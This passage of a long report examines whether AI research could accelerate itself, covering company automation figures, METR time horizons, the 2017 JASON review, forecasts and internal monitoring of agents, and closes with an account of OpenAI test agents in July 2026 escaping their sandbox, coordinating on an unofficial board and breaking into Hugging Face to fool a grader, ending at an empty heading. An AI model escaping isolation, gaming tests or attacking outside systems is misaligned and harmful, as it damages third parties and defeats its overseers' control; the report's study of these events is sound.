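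A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that *r* measures the return on labour and experimental computing together, and that the two contribute equally to research. With fixed hardware, doubling software ability then multiplies the research per month by only the square root of 2, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.5) times as long as the last. At r = 1.5, the intervals grow by about 12 per cent instead of shrinking by a fifth, so there is no explosion. Progress would accelerate at this *r* only if labour accounted for more than two thirds of research effort.

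The true share is unknown, partly because nobody knows how large experiments have to be. Researchers often test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. If this keeps working, software progress will reduce the computing each experiment needs, and computing may not be a serious obstacle. But some ideas only show their value at full size. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-only explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

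Partial automation has a similar effect. Suppose the cost of training a model has two equal parts, and AI can reduce only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that part, the total cost would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the other part too.

Training time could also limit acceleration. A large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not by itself shorten it. In the example with r = 1.5, the fifth doubling should take only 2.4 months. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, ability would double every three months from that point on. It would still grow sixteenfold each year, but the doublings would stop getting faster. Laboratories could partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of starting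 afresh, or by making training more efficient.

### What the companies have measured

Anthropic gives every new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

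The comparison is a little unfair to people, since a researcher given a month might get well past four. The improvement between the two models is still large, and the checks make it hard to fake. But Anthropic set the goal, the starting code and the measure of success in advance, and most research does not start with these.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the agents may have learned more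 about doing well on this test than about supervision.

In September 2026 the company published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without any human. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above level 3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that a system at that level would find a problem, work out a solution, test it and put it into use by itself.

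A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, grouped under 542 headings. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then assigned the level. The ratings therefore came from Anthropic's own product, and outsiders cannot yet check them against the records. The sudden rise could also exaggerate the change in ability. If many tasks were already near the top of level 3, a modest improvement would have moved them all to level 4 at about the same time.

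OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 working days of activity for every day worked by a person, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. These figures measure how much the staff use the system, not how much useful work it does.

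OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed tasks of different lengths, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in at least once, so the name "intern" seems fair. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI offered a different kind of evidence on 6 October, when it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing 722 manuscripts from an unpublished model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. As in Anthropic's coding task, a model doing mathematics can find out at once whether it has succeeded, and it needs no experiments on thousands of chips. Success in mathematics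 is good evidence that AI can solve hard problems when it gets reliable feedback. In AI research, a model can get such feedback on some questions, but not on whether a question was worth investigating.

### Research without a fixed measure of success

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without such a measure. They worked with two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the main question of each paper, six days to answer it, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate credits for experiments. It could use the internet, but the papers' answers were not online. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as if they had been submitted to the conference.

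The human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed ideas much like the original researchers' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When automated reviewers pointed out problems, many of which the human reviewers later raised too, the agents added caveats to their papers and carried on. They finished with hours to spare and more than half the model budget unspent, so a lack of time or money does not explain the failure.

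Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same faults, which suggests that the problem was not limited to one model. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the experiment needs to be repeated with those.

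An earlier automated system got a paper through peer review at a workshop attached to a major conference. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the system's developers submitted three papers and only one passed, and workshops can be less strict than the main conference. Peer review is also partly random. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were run again.

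Anthropic has some evidence that newer Claude models have better judgement than older ones. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the person's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so the test cannot show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

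Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), interprets the scores on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

If AI were already greatly speeding up research, the first sign might be that staff got more done. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research employees how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

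People are poor judges of how much AI increases their output. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on an earlier staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and how the questions were framed, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, tried to avoid surveys by starting from the eightfold rise in code. Every economic model he used implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

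Faster researchers do not speed up the whole laboratory by the same amount, because they still wait for chips and training runs. Anthropic estimated that AI had not doubled its overall rate of progress, and that doing so would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this estimate is far too cautious, and that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough to double progress.

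The two positions lead to different conclusions from the same survey. Suppose employees really were four times as productive, and the pace of progress varies as a fixed power of their productivity. If doubling the pace takes a fortyfold gain in productivity, as Anthropic's estimate implies, a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 30 per cent. On Redwood's figure, the increase would be about 80 per cent. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by measuring how fast its models improve for a given amount of computing and publishing the result.

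Cunningham and colleagues approached the question from the other direction, by asking how large the gain would have to be for progress to sustain itself. They measured models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return on research × rise in research effort per index point × index points gained from better software > 1

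The first quantity is estimated at 1, because software efficiency and research resources had each been roughly tripling every year. The last is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains on the index when training becomes 2.7 times as efficient. The condition therefore holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

To see how close laboratories were to the threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. A fourfold rise in productivity over those 16 points, which is probably an overestimate, would be about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold of 15 per cent per point would have required about a ninefold rise.

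The margin is less secure than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that software efficiency is growing tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure, the return on research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. The error could also run the other way, because laboratories have recently increased the computing they give to AI agents very quickly, which would lower the return. The calculation suggests that laboratories have probably not reached the threshold yet, but it cannot rule out that one is already close. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising.

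Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce superintelligence. AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper, because a computer can check each improvement within minutes, but improve much more slowly at strategy or persuasion. The resulting system would be superhuman at programming, mathematics and perhaps hacking. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow kind of acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one. Such a system would still be dangerous, but people could exploit its weaknesses in areas where it lacks quick and reliable feedback.

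### Keeping control inside a company

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so an intelligence explosion could begin before anyone outside the company knew the model existed. Chan and colleagues worry that the company itself might also lose track of what was happening. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and gradually lose the skill to recognise them. A misaligned system that helped train its successor could pass on its own aims, and the company would then be relying on a series of models it had never properly controlled.

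In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked their actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 out of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for review, but only about 50 of these reached a human. AI therefore does almost all the supervision, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to make AI supervise AI reliably.

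They want governments to require the leading companies to report, in a standard form, how much of their research AI does, how quickly software is improving, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labour. The spending figures would also allow much better estimates of *r*. Independent inspectors might work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'.

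The paper also suggests that governments prepare to limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and keep some automated research on networks with no outside connection. It acknowledges that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. Pachocki went further than the paper by calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI published its research figures, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

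OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a partial slowdown would achieve less than expected. On 7 August it restricted work on its new Astra model because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, and this offset about 85 per cent of the drop. A rule that restricted only the most dangerous model would leave a laboratory's chips free for research on the next one.

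## The 2017 JASON review and the case that superintelligence is distant

In January 2017, JASON told the Pentagon in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* that it saw no sign of a breakthrough towards AGI. JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, often on secret work. It gave technical reasons for its view, and nearly ten years of progress have since tested most of them.

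### What the Pentagon asked

The Pentagon's research office thought that its robots coped badly with unpredictable surroundings and that a science of general intelligence would fix this. It asked the panel four questions. Had researchers made the breakthroughs a machine would need to acquire knowledge of any kind? Could machines reason and plan in large, uncertain settings? Did anyone understand human social thinking well enough to build machines that people would trust? And could anyone verify that AI agents would do what their makers wanted?

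JASON answered "Generally speaking, no" to the question about knowledge, because the enormous recent progress had come in one field at a time. On planning, the panel thought deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, worked in some partly known settings such as city driving, but not because anyone had created elements of general intelligence. It answered "No" to the question about trust and called the verification of AI agents "immature".

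The panel defined AI by its focus on particular tasks, whereas AGI could perform any intellectual task that a human can and would sustain long-term goals of its own. It complained that the word "autonomy" blurs this distinction. An "autonomous" weapon follows rules, perhaps very complicated ones, and the panel did not consider it even a small step towards a machine that sets its own aims.

Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had recently warned that AI might end the human race. JASON replied that such claims "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, since they concerned AGI, a small research area that was not advancing quickly. The panel had heard only unclassified briefings, mostly from academics, so its judgement covered open research, not anything the Pentagon or a company might have been building in private.

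The panel therefore advised the Pentagon to fund basic research across the fastest-moving areas, help turn AI into a proper engineering discipline, and keep its spending on AGI "modest". None of the military uses the Pentagon was then planning depended on AGI, and the panel thought AI to assist people was much closer. It also wanted the Pentagon to employ experts to follow the field, which would have been a cheap way to notice if the panel's judgement went out of date.

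Some readers overstated the conclusion. Motherboard ran the headline *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. Steven Aftergood, in a summary for the Federation of American Scientists, wrote that sentient machines were far over the horizon and might always remain fiction. JASON had written only that there were "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI. The panel gave no date or probability, and did not discuss superintelligence separately. The lack of signs is also weak evidence that such a revolution is distant, since deep learning, as the panel noted, had succeeded unexpectedly after decades of neglect.

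### How JASON's reasons have held up

The panel thought superintelligence was distant mainly because AI advanced in one field at a time. It gave the example of Go. In 1997 a New York Times article had predicted that a computer would need something like human intuition to beat a Go champion, but Google's AlphaGo beat one in 2016 with a specialised system that could do nothing else. The panel's argument is much weaker now, because a single language model can write software, translate, summarise a contract and attempt a proof.

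One of these abilities has grown quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the best model solved about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch had corrected and shortened the set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections cannot explain most of the gap. Late in November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and a human collaborator had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The claim comes from one newsletter, and mathematicians will need time to examine it.

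Mathematics is only one field. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what the Pentagon asked about in 2017, because it consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of about 0.5 per cent in March 2026 and 62.7 per cent in September. Both scores were achieved with the same general-purpose software connecting the model to the games. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

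JASON also thought that deep learning depended on large collections of hand-labelled examples. But the same report describes how to train a network on ordinary sentences by making it predict each next word, which needs no hand-labelling because the text itself provides the labels. Five months later, Google researchers published the Transformer, which made this method work at a very large scale. The panel had also seen how its judgement might fail. It showed a photograph of a street musician and remarked that no machine could discuss whether a passer-by was about to tip him, but added that a large enough record of human activity might change that.

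JASON also underestimated how much computing AI training would come to use. In 2016 developers designed networks that 8 to 16 graphics chips could train within two weeks, and JASON put a training run at 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations. By 2025 the largest known run had used about 4 × 10²⁶, at least 400,000 times as many. Chip improvement had slowed by the time of the review, so the panel expected most gains to come from better chip designs and more efficient networks. It did not foresee that companies would buy hundreds of thousands of chips.

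Of the JASON panel's arguments, its warning about reliability has held up best. The panel described an experiment in which researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network changed its answer from panda, with 57.7 per cent confidence, to gibbon, with 99.3 per cent. The panel argued that nobody could know how a network with millions of adjustable numbers would respond to every input, and that is still true of much larger networks. This offers little reassurance about AGI, because if it did arrive, then by the panel's own account nobody could verify that it would do what people wanted.

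The panel made one error in the other direction when they wrote that policy now held back self-driving cars more than technology did. Waymo did not open a service without safety drivers to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. In a later chapter, the panel expected military ground vehicles to need at least another decade of difficult work.

Their remaining point was that no machine could sustain long-term goals. This is still true in the strict sense that people assign the goals. But AI agents now pursue an assigned goal for hours and choose the steps themselves, and researchers have tried to measure how much they can accomplish.

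### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measurement comes from METR. It gives models a range of software tasks and finds or estimates how long a human expert needs for each. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI takes to do it.

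*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), about 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That is a 180-fold increase, or one doubling every 4.7 months. METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, but even the lowest value implies a doubling every 5.6 months, so the growth is much better established than the latest figure.

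The test now has too few difficult tasks for the most capable models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warns that higher values are unreliable. METR (2026) measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

Critics doubt that the scale means much even where METR has enough tasks. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to measuring difficulty by human working time and to setting the success threshold at 50 per cent. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are artificial because a computer scores them, no other agents interfere and mistakes have minor consequences. He adds that METR's human times came from a small, unrepresentative group.

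*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested part of this objection using 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the step from GPT-4 to o1 less impressive than it looked, but it does not explain away the later growth, all of which took place above 30 minutes, where task length is a good measure of difficulty.

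METR released a new version in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but did worse where judgement mattered. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

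### High scores without reliability

The most practical argument that superintelligence is distant is that a high score on a well-defined test predicts little about performance in ordinary work, where employers need success nearly every time. The case no longer depends on AI failing difficult tests.

On METR's curve, the horizon falls sharply as the required success rate rises. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview's horizon as 4 hours at 80 per cent success. If its 50 per cent horizon was 16 hours, k is about 1, and the same curve gives a horizon of only 10 minutes at 99 per cent, so a system that seems close to replacing an engineer for two days may be dependable only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

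Real work seems even harder for AI. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He found a horizon at 80 per cent success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, and he thinks the gap is growing.

The answer depends heavily on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those that take four to eight. In October, then, they did better on the longer tasks than they had done in March on tasks half as long. Fitting METR's curve to these four numbers, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives roughly this:

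| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80 per cent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

So the same data showed AI advancing at close to METR's pace or hardly at all, depending on the measure. The agents had become much more likely to succeed at long tasks, but they still failed at many short ones. The 80 per cent values are rough, because they lie far outside the range of the data. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also cites OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

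The best reply is that some uses do not need reliability. If a computer can check the result, an agent that succeeds one time in three can try ten times and keep one that worked. This is true of much of mathematics and programming, and of an attacker looking for one flaw in a network, but not of a surgeon, or a general with one chance to act.

### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks the industry is taking the wrong approach. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

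One of his arguments concerns experience. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and from it the child has learned how objects fall, break and fit together, which people rarely write down. LeCun therefore wants systems that learn to predict the physical world and use those predictions to plan.

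He has also argued that errors accumulate, because a language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time. If each piece has a small chance e of making the answer wrong, the chance that an answer of n pieces is right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 pieces has almost no chance.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of the argument about errors. If mistakes accumulated, an agent's chance of completing a task would be squared when the task doubled in length. Agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so they should have completed about 21 per cent of the longer ones, but they completed 35 per cent. Agents run their code, notice that it fails and repair it, which the formula does not account for. Part of the difference may also come from tasks that are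 easy whatever their length.

LeCun's point about experience is harder to answer. Developers now train models on images and video as well as text, but nobody has shown that this gives them a child's grasp of the physical world. The strongest reply is that even if he is right about language models, superintelligence need not be distant, because language models that become good enough at AI research could help find the better method he is looking for.

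### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to spread about as slowly. Inventing a method and building a useful product are separate steps, and people then have to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to profit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, regulation and caution slow adoption further. In a follow-up guide that September, they stressed that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable.

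They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, but are far more powerful because they have tools, knowledge and institutions. A cleverer machine would gain power only as fast as people gave it access to these. For some tasks, it may also be impossible to do much better than humans. An election depends so much on chance that even a perfect reasoner could not forecast it much better than a good team of people.

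This is a strong reason to doubt that AI will transform the whole economy within a few years, but a weaker reason to dismiss the dangers in this report. An AI laboratory's own staff use its model before hospitals or factories adopt it, and a hostile system can use a computer it has broken into without anyone's permission. We can also infer little about hacking or weapons design from the limits on forecasting elections, because nobody knows how far AI could surpass the best humans in those fields.

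Kapoor has helped to test his position. He was among the researchers whose agents failed to produce acceptable conference papers, and he told MIT Technology Review in November that the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him. If models start to pass such tests, his position will depend more on the argument about power.

### Limits of computing, energy and money

The training run of 2025 was 400,000 times as large as the upper end of JASON's range for 2016, so the computing used in training grew about fourfold every year. Another nine years at that rate would lead to a run of 1.6 × 10³² operations. Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project needed 7.4 gigawatts for 2 × 10²⁹. With the same hardware, the larger run would need nearly 6,000 gigawatts, well above the world's average electricity consumption. Chips will become more efficient, but the growth has to slow at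 some point, and a lack of money may limit it before a lack of electricity does.

Better methods could make up for some of this. In November METR published an investigation of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of the investigation on trust.

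If growth in computing power slows around 2030 and AI still cannot do research by itself, progress might take decades longer. A forecaster can therefore reasonably think that superintelligence is more likely to come either quite soon or much later than at some point in between.

Money may distort judgement as well as limit growth. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that investors and company leaders sustain belief in AGI by promising a vast transformation at an indefinite date, which makes the promise impossible to disprove. This fits many public statements but fits the dated forecasts poorly, since anyone can check them when the date arrives. A motive to exaggerate also does not make a measurement wrong, particularly one made by METR or a university.

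### What forecasters expect

The most cautious large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026. Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Including the 20 per cent chance of no AGI this century would push these medians later.

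In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to the public, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The earlier milestone mostly involves conversation, school-level tests and an old Atari game, so reaching it may be weak evidence of research ability. The later one includes assembling a model car from its instructions, so its forecast date depends partly on expected progress in robotics.

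The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the shortest of the well-known timelines. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI programmers surpass the best humans in March 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The group presented this scenario as plausible, not as a median forecast, and has since revised its forecasts. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

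Different definitions of AGI explain much of the roughly two-decade gap between the forecasts of 2028 or 2032 and the forecast of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform good professionals in every office job, so its date depends on the job that takes AI longest to master. But superintelligence would also meet that definition, or very nearly, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2050 must also doubt that recursive improvement will produce superintelligence much earlier.

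The rest comes largely from which trend a forecaster trusts. Suppose the aim is for AI to complete a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is seven doublings from METR's figure of 16 hours in spring 2026. If each doubling takes four months, AI gets there in the summer of 2028. If each takes seven months, the older pace, it gets there in 2030. OpenAI's data on real work give about the end of 2030 for a 50 per cent success rate and 2046 for 80 per cent.

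So the choice between "usually fails half the time" and "usually works" moves the date by about 16 years, even when the facts are agreed. But the late date is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If OpenAI's agents had completed 34 per cent of the longest tasks in October instead of 35, the fitted curve would be steeper and the date would be 2037. Even a machine that could do a year's work might not be superintelligent.

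### Errors in both directions

Some forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50 per cent time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 was already at 12 hours in February. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast felt much too conservative. The Forecasting Research Institute has also concluded from recent test results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

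Others have expected too much, as I. J. Good and the planners of Strategic Computing did. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* forecast for the length of real tasks AI can now do was more than 100 times too high. The forecast had warned that its scale, taken from METR, might not match real work, but many readers ignored the warning. As early as 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out that METR's study did not predict AGI within five years and was even evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

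People have tended to expect too much of machines that must work reliably in messy surroundings, such as DARPA's land vehicle and the self-driving car, and too little where a computer can check the answer, as in Go, mathematics and short programming tasks. JASON's 2017 report made both mistakes. It said that only administrative obstacles remained for self-driving cars, and it contained no hint of the general-purpose language models that were about to appear.

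## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and by the usual definition they were rogue AI. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. JASON wrote in 2017 that methods for verifying the behaviour of AI agents were immature. They were still immature in 2026, so the defence depended on people noticing what the agents were doing and stopping them.

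### The test and the message board

OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards that block such work in its public products, because it wanted to measure their full ability. Its systems were supposed to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents.

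From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95 per cent of those that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which the company had trained to persist and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using.

Many of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw in question gave no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers put the share at 30 to 40 per cent, and 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks kept looking for other methods. On 8 July some of them found that they could leave messages for one another on a server they all used to install software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board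 by the end of 13 July. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there had never been solved by any model.

The agents organised themselves quickly. The main board began late in the evening when one agent asked for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, the first agent passed its notes to a newer one that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. This second agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chance of passing but might help the rest. The agents also adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting each other's work, but they still came into conflict.

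OpenAI thinks its training contributed to this. It had taught its models to work together through an official tool, but some also learned during training to set up unofficial channels, and the training rewarded them for doing so.

### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the messages and to the agents' written reasoning, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the grader would check how they had obtained the flag. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI's own report describes them as trying to find solutions online.

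About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face to get around such a grader, but OpenAI had not set one up. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it might help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. Copies of one model share its faults, so a defender cannot count on some of them to refuse.

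Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, but their investigation had serious limits. The three spent six days at OpenAI, took no fee and received about 1,300 transcripts. These were far too many to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. They caught several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also limited the investigation to dates that excluded the earlier warning signs and the later break-in to its own systems.

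### What they reached

On 10 July an agent found access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, a Saturday, another attack extracted some of the company's own credentials from Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon an agent ran a command on one of these servers for the first time, and within 13 hours the agents had administrator access to several groups of the company's machines.

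By Monday 13 July the agents had run code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging. One agent proposed a change to the company's private source code, but the change never reached the live service.

The accounts differ on whether the agents took users' data. Hugging Face said they took none, according to SANS, which trains security staff. But OpenAI describes an agent downloading a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to another hacking test, so Hugging Face may not have counted it as ordinary user data.

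### Who noticed, and when

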